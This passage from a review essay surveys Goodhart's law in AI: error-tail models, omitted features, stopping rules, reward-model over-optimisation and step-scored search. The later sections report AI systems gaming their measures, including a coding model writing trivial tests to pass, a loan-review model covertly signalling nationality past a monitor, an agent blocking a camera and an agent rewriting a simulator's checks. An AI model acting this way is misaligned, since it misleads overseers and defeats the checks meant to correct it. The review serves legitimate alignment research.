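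An exponential error distribution lies between the two cases. Each further unit of error lowers the probability by the same factor, and the true value levels off without falling. If the goal also has a heavy tail, the result depends on which tail is heavier. If the goal's tail is heavier, the goal produces most of the extreme scores, and the proxy gets better as selection increases.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest, as a rule of thumb, that keeping a smaller share of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal. Even a correlation of 0.99 would then mean keeping at least the top 14 per cent. The rule comes from a limit in which the discrepancy is very small, and it can be far too cautious elsewhere. In the example above, the rule gives a cutoff at the top 52 per cent, although the true value keeps rising until about the top 11 per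 cent.

### When the error depends on the goal

So far we have assumed that the discrepancy is unrelated to the goal, but in practice the two are often linked. For example, a chess program that has grabbed several pawns may have a high score because it neglected its king.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow such links. If goal and discrepancy are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, then candidates that score above a high threshold m have an average true value of about

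m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

If both variances are 1, this is half of m for any covariance above −1, as in the independent case. But the covariance changes how high the proxy gets. With a covariance of 0.5, the best of 100 candidates scores 4.34 and has a true value of 2.17. With a covariance of −0.5, the figures are 2.51 and 1.25.

Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that, among candidates with the same proxy score, negative covariance improves the goal when the goal varies more than the discrepancy. But negative covariance also makes high scores rarer, so it usually worsens the result for a designer who picks the best of a fixed number of candidates.

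In the jointly normal case, the average true value changes linearly as the proxy rises, so dependence cannot make it rise and then fall. If the line slopes downwards, the proxy is harmful from the start, and an ordinary sample of cases would reveal this.

Heavy tails combined with dependence are worse than either alone. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second example, the goal is never negative and averages 1, and large discrepancies occur mostly when the goal is close to 0. With one choice of parameters, about one in 400 candidates scores above 20 on the proxy, and the average true value of those candidates is about 0.0025. Extreme selection drives the goal to its lowest possible value in this example, rather than back to its ordinary average as it did when the discrepancy was independent.

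They add that the goal falls faster when the discrepancy has a lighter tail, which sounds paradoxical. This again compares candidates with the same score, and a lighter tail makes that score rarer. If the designer instead keeps a fixed, very small share of candidates, their formulas give the same average true value for every tail in the example, and it roughly equals the share kept.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already constructed an even worse case. The discrepancy between proxy and goal averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal, so a designer who checked its mean and variance would find nothing wrong. But the discrepancy has a heavier tail where the goal's value is lower, and the average true value falls without limit as selection on the proxy increases.

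El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation program whose users come to prefer whatever they have already seen, an effect the program's designers underestimate. Across 100,000 settings of the program, the designers' measure correlated with user satisfaction at 0.8. The highest satisfaction score was 56,539, but the setting that scored best on the designers' measure had a satisfaction score of only 986. They call the model very simple and do not treat it as strong evidence about real recommendation systems.

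### Features that the proxy leaves out

These models assume a distribution for the discrepancy without explaining what causes the discrepancy. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell suggested one source in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In their model, the true objective depends on several features of the world, the proxy includes only some of them, and all the features compete for limited resources.

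Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, illustrates the model with two features, x and y. The true objective is x + y and the proxy is x alone. Neither feature can fall below 0, and the budget requires that 2^x + 2^y be at most 20. Suppose the agent starts with 3 of each, first uses up its spare resources, and then gives up y to get more x:

| x | y | True objective |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
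| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that an agent that reaches the maximum of its proxy in such a model leaves every feature the proxy omits at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the agent could lower it slightly, use the freed resource to raise a feature the proxy includes, and score more. In chess, the shared resource might be moves. A program that scores material but not king safety will use every move to win pieces as long as there are pieces to win.

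Driving the omitted features to their minimum is not always bad. If the constraint were x + y ≤ 5 and the true objective x + 2y, an agent that maximised y alone would also maximise the true objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add a condition called compactness, which requires that the states the constraint allows at or above any given level of the true objective form a closed and bounded set, ignoring the lower limits on the features. This prevents an agent from making up for unlimited losses in one feature with gains in another. They prove that the condition holds exactly when maximising any proxy that omits a feature can push the true objective below any given level, provided that some omitted feature can fall far enough.

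Neth argues that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the omitted features may not be able to fall that far. If the agent in the example starts with 2 of each feature, the true objective goes from 4 to 4.25, so maximising the proxy helps even though the condition is met. It is too strong because it excludes any true objective with a worst possible value. Chess has one, since nothing is worse than losing, yet a chess program can fail by neglecting its king.

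He proposes two other conditions. Under minimal balance, every one of the best feasible states has at least one omitted feature above its minimum, so an agent that maximises the proxy misses the best result. Under actual balance, some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and every feasible state where that feature is at its minimum is worse than the present one, so maximising the proxy is worse than doing nothing. The start at 3 and 3 meets actual balance, but the start at 2 and 2 does not.

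These conditions fit the examples better, but actual balance assumes much of what it is supposed to explain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem shows that every omitted feature ends at its minimum, and actual balance only adds that this outcome is bad. Whether it is bad has to be settled case by case. The theorem also covers only the final state, so it doesn't show how soon the harm begins.

A more basic assumption is that improving a feature always uses up resources. Castling in chess makes the king safer and brings a rook into play with the same move. A program that scores positions only by how active its rooks are will therefore sometimes protect its king by accident, and the model leaves out such benefits.

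### How often the true reward falls

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often a proxy turns harmful in small simulated worlds. They used grids with two exits, grids with a cliff that the agent could slip off, worlds with random connections between states, and branching trees. In each world they drew two random reward functions, took one as the true reward, and made ten proxies by mixing increasing amounts of the other into it.

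They then optimised each proxy with increasing strength, from an agent that acts at random to one that follows the best policy for the proxy. In 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases, the true reward rose and then fell. This figure includes any fall, however small, and depends on the mixture of worlds and rewards they chose. The result shows that the pattern can occur without a specially constructed example, but for most of these imperfect proxies, more optimisation never reduced the true reward.

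Their explanation is geometric. Any policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a shape with flat sides and no dents. The total reward is a weighted sum of the frequencies, so each reward function corresponds to the direction in this space in which the total reward rises fastest.

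We can picture the shape as a room. The proxy rises fastest due north, and the true reward rises fastest 60 degrees east of north. An agent that walks 10 metres north gains 10 on the proxy and 10 × cos 60°, or 5, on the true reward. Then it reaches a wall that runs north-west. The proxy now rises fastest along the wall, and walking another 10 metres that way adds 7.1 to it. But this direction is 105 degrees from the one in which the true reward rises fastest, so the true reward falls by 2.6.

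If the wall ran north-east, the same 10 metres would raise the true reward by 9.7. If the true reward pointed only 30 degrees east of north, even following the north-west wall would not lower it. A smaller angle between proxy and goal therefore makes a fall in the true reward less likely. Because the room has no dents, each new wall turns the agent further from due north, so the risk of a fall grows the longer the agent keeps optimising.

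### When to stop

This picture leads to a stopping rule. The designer needs an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. At each stage, the agent divides the proxy reward it gains per unit of distance by what it would gain per unit by moving straight in the proxy's direction. It stops when this ratio falls below sin θ, because going further would lower the reward under some reward function within θ of the proxy.

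Along the north-west wall, the ratio is cos 45°, or 0.71. The agent stops at the wall if the limit is 60 degrees, since 0.71 is below sin 60° (0.87), but continues if the limit is 30 degrees, since sin 30° is only 0.5. Under the 60-degree limit, it would also stop at a north-east wall, even though the true reward would have kept rising, because the rule depends only on the proxy and so gives the same result at both walls.

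In the experiments, the rule always prevented the true reward from falling. However, it lost an average of about 10 per cent of the reward in the randomly connected worlds and about 44 per cent in the cliff worlds. The losses varied a lot, and half the runs in the randomly connected worlds lost almost nothing.

The rule protects the designer only if the limit on the angle is correct. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from occasional expert judgments of the true reward. Neth considers a looser version, in which the designer stops when things get worse and then builds a better proxy. This version doesn't require an estimate of the angle, but the designer has to notice the decline and connect it with the proxy before the damage is serious.

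### Staying close to familiar behaviour

In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan start from how well the proxy tracks the goal under an existing policy, which designers often know. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and ending up with less true reward than the existing policy earns.

A proxy with correlation r can be split into a part that follows the true reward and an unrelated part. A new policy can raise the unrelated part only by visiting a different mix of situations. If D measures the difference between the two mixes, and gains are in standard deviations under the existing policy, then

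true gain ≥ (proxy gain − D√(1 − r²))/r.

Suppose that r is 0.9 and the proxy rises by one standard deviation. If the agent keeps to half of the situations the existing policy visits, in their usual proportions, D is 1 and the true gain is at least 0.63. If it keeps to a fifth, D is 2 and the guaranteed gain falls to 0.14. At a tenth, D is 3 and the formula allows a loss of up to 0.34, though the true reward may still rise.

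The formula supports a penalty on D during training. Many designers penalise unusual actions instead, but a few such actions can take an agent into situations the existing policy never reaches, where nobody has measured the correlation.

### A proxy that helps a constrained agent

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a stronger conclusion about agents that optimise without such a constraint. It considers an agent that knows exactly how its environment works and maximises a fixed proxy that depends only on outcomes. In one example, a coding agent manages an electricity grid and scores points for avoiding outages and passing simulation tests. The agent raises the limits at which equipment shuts down for safety, then rewrites the simulator so that its code still passes.

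Random behaviour would do little harm here, because getting any change into the grid's software takes skill. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a proxy that keeps a capable agent safe must contain a minimum amount of information about what the designer wants. They estimate that this minimum could be millions or billions of terabytes.

That estimate is open to doubt. Their bound multiplies the number of outcomes the designer must plan for by roughly the information needed to pick out one safe outcome. They suggest terabytes for the second factor because a full description of an outcome might be that long. But picking out any safe outcome takes much less information than describing it, unless safe outcomes are unimaginably rare. If maximising an unrelated reward gives about 0.01 on their scale, the safety threshold is 0.5, and the agent can bring about any particular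 outcome one time in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. They relax this by letting groups of similar outcomes share a value, but the agent still can't learn anything about one group from another.

They also prove a more hopeful theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information a proxy is allowed to contain, some proxy within that limit, optimised at some strength, lets the agent do better than the best policy chosen without that information. The agent starts from an even mixture of the policies that look best beforehand, then shifts probability towards those with higher proxy scores, while a penalty limits how far it can shift. With optimisation strength λ, a policy that scores M on the proxy gets a weight proportional to e^(λM).

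An invented example shows why a moderate strength works best. Of a million policies that look equally good beforehand, half score 1 on both the proxy and the true objective. One exploits a loophole and scores 10 on the proxy but −10 on the true objective. The rest score 0 on both.

| Strength λ | Average true value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.8 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.61 |
| 1.5 | −5.07 |
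| 2 | −9.91 |

At low strength, the agent favours the good half and chooses the loophole too rarely for it to matter. As the strength λ increases, the loophole policy's weight grows far faster than the others', and soon the agent chooses it almost every time. Between strengths of 1 and 1.5, the average suddenly goes from better than ignorance to far worse.

The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. It guarantees that a suitable proxy exists, but the designer's own proxy may not be suitable. If the proxy in the example gave every policy except the loophole a score of 0, any amount of optimisation would make things worse. The theorem also gives no method for finding the right strength of optimisation, and the guaranteed improvement could be tiny.

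The theorem also requires at least two policies that tie for best beforehand but turn out to differ. If one policy looks slightly better than the others, the starting mixture contains only that policy, and the penalty prevents the agent from choosing any other. Marklund and colleagues expect ties to be common when nobody knows anything about the environment. But a designer with a working system usually does know something, and would naturally start from that system's ordinary behaviour, as in Laidlaw's approach. The theorem does not cover this case.

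### The case for a general limit

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers should limit how strongly they optimise general-purpose AI systems. Its first premise is that developers cannot write down everything they want, so the training objective is always a proxy. Its second is that training never produces a system that fully satisfies even this proxy, because data, computing power and model size are finite. Some discrepancy from the goal is therefore unavoidable, and since nobody can write down the goal, nobody can work out how heavy the discrepancy's tail is or where further optimisation will start to do harm. The paper concludes that developers should stop training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restrict what the model can represent.

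The premises are plausible, but they are a better argument for caution than for any particular limit. If nobody can locate the breaking point, nobody can tell whether a given limit lies before or after it. A designer can use Karwowski's rule to find a definite place to stop, but only if they know how far the proxy might be from the goal. According to Maier and colleagues, developers of general-purpose systems do not know this.

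Maier and colleagues also call it a plausible default that more optimisation will eventually harm the goal. They rely on the results about heavy tails, which they acknowledge cover only specific distributions. They add that the discrepancy can grow in many ways because human preferences are complex. This complexity is a reason to expect large errors, but it does not show that errors have heavier tails than the goal. Karwowski and colleagues' experiments cannot show whether the default is right either, because random rewards in small worlds may have little in common with the objectives of large AI systems.

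The last step of the argument, from a harmful proxy to loss of human control, depends on the claim that capable agents tend to seek power. Thorstad's objections to that claim apply here too.

### Strength and depth

Nearly all of these results are about optimisation strength, meaning how many options an agent compares and how strongly it favours those with the highest proxy scores. In the tail models, strength is the share of candidates rejected. In Karwowski's experiments and in Goldilocks' Law, it is a setting that moves the agent from random choice towards the proxy's maximum. Neither quantity measures how far ahead the agent looks.

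An agent can have strength without depth, or the reverse. A chess program that looks one ply ahead and always plays the top-scoring move has full strength but very little depth. A program that follows each line for ten plies but then chooses its move almost at random has depth but very little strength.

In ordinary search, each extra ply adds leaves and so gives the program more chances to find an overrated one. But deeper search also changes the distribution of the discrepancy, because more of the leaves are real outcomes with no discrepancy. The model of selection on a discrepancy leaves out this effect, since it keeps the distribution fixed as the number of candidates grows.

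Limiting how strongly a program prefers its top-scoring move can therefore have the opposite effect from limiting how far ahead it searches. The first limit makes a chess program depend less on its piece count, while limiting it to two plies makes it depend more on that count because its search seldom reaches checkmate. KataGo lost fewer games to the ring attack when it searched more, even though its evaluation network stayed the same.

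Planning further ahead can also do harm even when the agent optimises no more strongly. The walker reached its goal when it planned one step ahead but stopped reaching it when it planned two. It took the plan with the highest reward at both depths, so no rule about how strongly to optimise would have revealed the problem in advance.

Karwowski and colleagues found that true reward fell less severely for short-sighted agents. This may not favour shallow planning, because they define the true reward and the proxy with the same discount factor, so a short-sighted agent is apparently measured against a goal that discounts the future just as heavily. A designer who cares about the distant future could still lose a great deal from such an agent without the comparison showing it.

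## From 2022: Language models guided by learned scores

Most results on over-optimisation so far come from small simulated worlds or assumed distributions of error. Researchers can measure the same effects in large systems by studying language models, because their trainers nearly always need a proxy. The trainers want answers that help the person who asked, but finding out whether an answer helped can take days, as with a business plan or a large piece of software, and often nobody can measure it at all.

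Some tasks largely avoid this problem. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes training with verifiable rewards, the usual method in mathematics and programming. A program checks the model's answer against a known correct one and might give 1 point for a match and 0 otherwise. An essay or a piece of advice has no answer key. For these, trainers show people pairs of answers to the same question, ask which is better, and fit a neural network to their choices. This network is a reward model. It gives each answer a score r, and a standard formula converts the difference between two scores into the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B:

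P = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If one answer scores 1 point higher than another, the predicted chance that a person will prefer it is 73 per cent. The trainers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

Answer keys and ordinary reward models score finished answers, so neither helps a program choose the next line partway through a long calculation. A process reward model scores each step of an unfinished answer, so it serves the same purpose as an evaluation function at a leaf of a search tree.

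### Over-optimisation curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the score on the true objective changes as a language model optimises a reward model more strongly. Human judgments were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" reward, as the true objective. They had this model label 100,000 pairs of answers, then used 90,000 of them to train the proxies, which were smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

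They optimised each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. They compared amounts of optimisation using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far behaviour has moved from the original model's. It is the average, over answers produced after optimisation, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. For best-of-n sampling it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 for 100 answers.

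If d is the square root of this divergence, the gold reward R closely followed these formulas:

- best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly further optimisation erodes it. For illustration, take best-of-n sampling with α = 1 and β = 0.2:

| Answers sampled | KL divergence | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
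| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |
| 10 million | 15.1 | 0.86 |

The reward peaks at d = α/(2β), here about 1,400 answers. It then declines slowly because each extra unit of divergence takes nearly three times as many answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results when they tested it on up to 60,000.

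Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimised further before the gold reward fell. A larger language model started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller model's. Penalising divergence during reinforcement learning had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

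Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to extremal Goodhart effects, because in the normal model described earlier, selecting for error slows the gain but never reverses it. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the training data, and the proxy might keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

The gold reward was also a model of human preferences, so the curves show how the scores from two reward models diverge. If both overvalue long answers, the experiment cannot detect that mistake, and the actual quality of the answers could start to decline earlier than the curves show. People also sometimes choose an answer that only appears to do what they want. In an earlier project that Gao and colleagues mention, a robotic hand learned from human feedback to look as if it had grasped a ball.

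*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. Its errors were half as large as those of a quadratic curve. Over-optimisation therefore doesn't require an explicit score. However, success was measured by how often GPT-4 preferred the answers, so the judgments again came from a model instead of people.

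### How far more comparisons help

Gao and colleagues found that more training data gave better proxies, but no simple formula for how much better. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the designer allows, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K}).

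Their argument treats optimisation as choosing from a list. Suppose the true qualities of all possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of the answers are relevant to any given question. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so about 2pM of these are relevant. The comparisons say nothing about the rest. The best of N normal draws lies at most σ√(2 log N) above the average, which leads to a ceiling of

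σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

If p is 1 in 100, raising M from 3,000 to 300,000 lifts the ceiling on the gain from 2.9 to 4.2 standard deviations, an increase of less than half for a hundred times as much data. By a separate argument, the gain is at most σ√(2K), however good the data are. The designer should therefore let K grow in line with log(pM), since a smaller K wastes data and a larger one cannot raise the ceiling.

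The theorem explains why true quality has a ceiling, but not why Gao and colleagues saw it fall. The ideal proxy in the proof scores each answer by its expected true quality given the comparisons, and optimising this score more strongly never makes the expected result worse. A fall must therefore come from differences between the trained reward model and this ideal proxy.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n selection reached. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in this peak and one based on log M explained 99.0 per cent, so the data do not distinguish between them.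 For the two larger proxies, the √(log M) curve fitted better by a statistically significant margin.

Aouad and colleagues saw the same pattern when they reweighted the sampled answers instead of picking the best one and, a little less clearly, when they added noise that changed a third of the labels. The finding that returns diminish quickly is therefore better supported than the exact formula. They did not use human judgments or train the language model further, and they name both as next steps.

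### Searching with step scores

By scoring individual steps, a process reward model lets a language model search for an answer much as a chess program searches for a move. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that a model with 3 billion parameters, guided by step scores, was about as accurate as one with 32 billion on three sets of mathematics problems. Search can thus compensate for a model's much smaller size, at least where the step scores are good.

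Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, trained such a scorer without human labels. They had the language model continue many times from each step of a partial solution and recorded how often it reached the right answer. A score of 0.6 means the model would finish correctly from that step about 60 per cent of the time. The score estimates what the model usually achieves, which can be much lower than V*.

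They had first tried a scorer trained on human judgments of GPT-4's solutions. Even best-of-n sampling easily exploited it, probably because their own model, a version of PaLM 2, wrote different kinds of solutions. Samuel's checkers program had a similar problem when its search reached positions that never occurred in master games. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) likewise argues that the best search method depends on the reward model, which may have learned from another language model's output.

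Snell and colleagues compared three ways of using their scorer on 500 competition problems:

- Best-of-n sampling generates complete solutions independently. It adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same final answer and picks the answer with the highest total.
- Beam search selects as it goes. With 16 beams and a width of 4, it generates 16 first steps, keeps the best 4, writes 4 continuations of each, and repeats this until the solutions are complete.
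- Lookahead search is beam search with a delayed score. Before scoring a step, it lets the model write up to three further steps, then uses the score at the end of that continuation.

With small budgets, beam search clearly beat best-of-n sampling. As the budget grew towards 256 solutions, its advantage shrank, and it often fell behind. These are averages, and the results varied greatly with problem difficulty. On easier problems, beam search became less accurate as its budget increased, while best-of-n sampling did not. On moderately hard problems, beam search was consistently better, and on the hardest, neither method made much progress.

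Snell and colleagues suggest that the scorer already scores most solutions to easy problems correctly, so further search mainly finds its remaining errors. Some of the solutions the search selected ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others were only one or two steps long. On harder problems, the model seldom finds a correct solution without guidance, and the scorer's guidance helps more than its errors hurt. By choosing the method according to difficulty, they nearly matched best-of-n sampling while using a quarter of the computation.

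### Depth or selection?

Lookahead search generally did worst for a given budget, which resembles lookahead pathology. But the extra steps it wrote counted against its budget, so with a budget of 256 and three steps of lookahead, it could use only 64 beams. Its poor result could come from having fewer candidates, even if looking ahead improved each choice. Snell and colleagues mention this extra computation, and also suggest that the most powerful search exploits the scorer the most. Separating the two explanations would require keeping the number of beams fixed and varying only the depth.

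The decline of beam search on easy problems is more informative, because that search used no lookahead, so stronger selection must have caused the decline. Beam search also selects more strongly than you would expect from the number of solutions. Keeping the best quarter of candidates at each of ten steps is roughly as selective as keeping one solution in a million, whereas best-of-n sampling with 256 solutions keeps at most one in 256.

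Lookahead helps less here than in chess, where a deeper search sometimes reaches checkmate. The program has no answer key, so it relies on the learned scorer even for finished solutions. Looking further ahead can still help if later steps are easier to score accurately, but no score is certain to be right.

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, varied only the width. At width k, their beam search kept k partial solutions and generated k continuations of each, so it chose among k² candidates. They tried widths from 1 to 4 on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, with three models of about 7 billion parameters. One scorer was a process reward model. The other was perplexity, which measures how surprising the language model finds its own text and needs no extra training. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

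| Model | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | Process reward model, width 1 | Process reward model, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama | 59.7 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral | 42.4 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 51.2 |

Wider search helped all three models with the process reward model and none with perplexity. This difference between the scorers is more certain than the two declines with perplexity. If the results at different widths are independent, Llama's drop of 5.4 points is only about one and a half times its standard error, and Mistral's is smaller.

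Dalal and colleagues explain the contrast with a model in which one candidate is correct and all the others are wrong. The correct one is better by Δ, and each score includes independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. They estimate that search stops helping beyond

1 + e^(Δ²/2σ²)

candidates. If Δ equals σ, the limit is 2.6, too few even for a width of 2. If Δ is 2.33 times σ, it is about 16, enough for a width of 4.

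The formula marks the point at which the best wrong candidate is expected to outscore the correct one, but searching can still be better than not searching beyond that point. With four candidates, one of them correct, and Δ equal to σ, the formula rules out searching, yet the correct candidate has the highest score about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for a random pick. With independent noise of this kind, choosing by score always beats choosing at random. If the declines in the table are real, perplexity must systematically favour some wrong answers, perhaps because a language model also assigns high probability to fluent but mistaken reasoning.

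Dalal and colleagues did not calculate the limits from measured values of Δ and σ, so the experiment is consistent with their formula but does not test it closely. Accuracy with the process reward model was still highest at width 4, so any turning point is at a larger width. They did not try larger widths because a single run at width 4 for one subject took about a week on one graphics processor.

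Designers can also use them to spot a weak scorer without knowing the right answers. In one subject, the two best candidates' scores were less than 0.1 apart in 44 per cent of 2,770 selections by perplexity. In one of these, the search rejected the correct answer by 0.009. When scores are this close, a wider search mostly increases the role of chance. A short trial at widths 1 and 2 is a more direct check, if the designer has some questions with known answers.

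### Training on one step at a time

All these searches choose among answers from a fixed language model. Reinforcement learning changes the model, and can teach it to take an early action only to raise a later score. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this multi-step reward hacking if it requires at least two steps that earn the reward together but not separately. The paper's method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, removes the training incentive for it.

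Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the discounted reward that follows. MONA credits it only with

immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. The overseer may look far ahead, but must judge the action without seeing what it leads to. Mathematically, this resembles the method of Cheng and colleagues with λ = 0, but they shortened the horizon to make learning easier. Farquhar and colleagues shorten it even for agents that could plan further, because they don't trust every plan such an agent might find.

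MONA was tested in three environments. In the first, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It was rewarded for writing valid and correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem, and then for passing its own tests. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write very simple tests and code that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but did better on the good tests.

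Suppose, for example, that simple and thorough tests both earn 0.95, and that the model's code passes all the simple tests but only 60 per cent of the thorough ones. Ordinary training favours simple tests because their total reward is 1.95, against 1.55 for thorough ones. Under MONA, both kinds of test earn 0.95, so the model has no reason to change the kind it writes. This protection depends on which kind the model writes initially. If thorough tests contained more mistakes, MONA would favour simple ones too.

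In the second environment, the model reviewed loan applications. It first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant using only its own summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time.

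With ordinary training, the model learned to covertly signal the applicant's nationality through its tone. It described the same finances more critically when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh, and the monitor did not detect this. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the model's performance dropped sharply, which confirmed that it was using nationality. The MONA model's performance did not change.

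The third was a small grid with two boxes, in which an agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead used one box to block the camera, then pushed both boxes in and earned 2 points. An agent trained with MONA pushed in one box, as intended.

They also varied the planning horizon and the quality of the approval in this third environment. When the approval was accurate, planning one step ahead was enough. When it was noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all, but too long a horizon brought back the trick with the camera. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave the intended behaviour. However, the accurate approval came from a policy that already behaved as intended, which designers of harder tasks would not have.

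### What MONA gives up

MONA works only if the approval does not depend on what actually happens. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model reached after reading the summary. The agent soon learned to influence the copy through its tone, and nationality affected the decisions again. The scorer that Snell and colleagues built learned from how solutions turned out, so it would also break this rule and may be a poor source of approval even if it helps a search.

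MONA does nothing to prevent harmful actions that are rewarded immediately. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected result. An agent can also gain by making an action look better to the overseer than it is. MONA only withholds the reward for multi-step schemes, so a model might still carry one out for some other reason.

MONA also gives up good strategies that the overseer does not understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that expert observers took for a mistake and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues consider MONA unnecessary for early 2025 systems and propose it for more capable ones whose plans people may no longer be able to check.

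The experiments give little evidence of how large this loss is. In the programming task, MONA did better on the true objective. In the loan task, it lost accuracy that depended on forbidden information, as intended. Neither task contained a legitimate strategy too surprising for the overseer to approve. In a task that did, the loss would depend on how much of the best plan the overseer could recognise one step at a time.

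### Do language-model agents plan?

The loan model wrote summaries that were useful only at the next step. It could have learned to do this without planning ahead as it wrote, because ordinary reinforcement learning credits earlier actions for later rewards. Similarly, a chess network can play a move that prepares an attack without searching any variations. Training with a long horizon can therefore produce farsighted behaviour in a system that does no lookahead when it acts.

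The length of the tasks an agent can finish is no better as a measure of its lookahead depth. An agent renaming a thousand files needs no lookahead, because each renamed file is visible progress, whereas a chess player avoiding a back-rank mate may need four plies. A record of completed tasks also depends on how completion is checked. In the programming task, ordinary training produced high scores and bad code. Giving an agent credit for such work overstates its ability, but that is a scoring error and not evidence of how far ahead the agent looks.

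A theorem by Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, connects success at sequences of goals with knowledge of consequences. They consider an agent that can pursue any goal made of up to n sub-goals in order, and whose chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. From this agent's choices alone, an observer can work out the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

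√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The observer offers the agent pairs of incompatible goals and notes which goal in each pair it pursues. A competent agent tends to choose the goal it is more likely to achieve, so the observer can estimate the probabilities from its choices. If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for sequences of 51 sub-goals and 0.03 for 501. Richens and colleagues prove that no such method can recover anything useful from agents that are competent only at goals they can reach with their next action.

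The theorem shows what information an agent's behaviour contains, but not how the agent uses that information. A network could encode the consequences of its actions in fixed responses or compute them each time it acts. The proof also assumes that the agent has a guaranteed success rate and that its environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent and reachable from one another. A language model working on the open internet meets neither condition.

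A direct test would use tasks in which the step that looks best leads to a worse result. Researchers could vary how many steps pass before the worse result appears, while keeping the number of options and the task length the same. An agent that chooses greedily would take that step however long the delay, while one that plans a few steps ahead would take it only when the delay is longer. The rules would have to be new to the agent, since otherwise it might avoid the step from habit.
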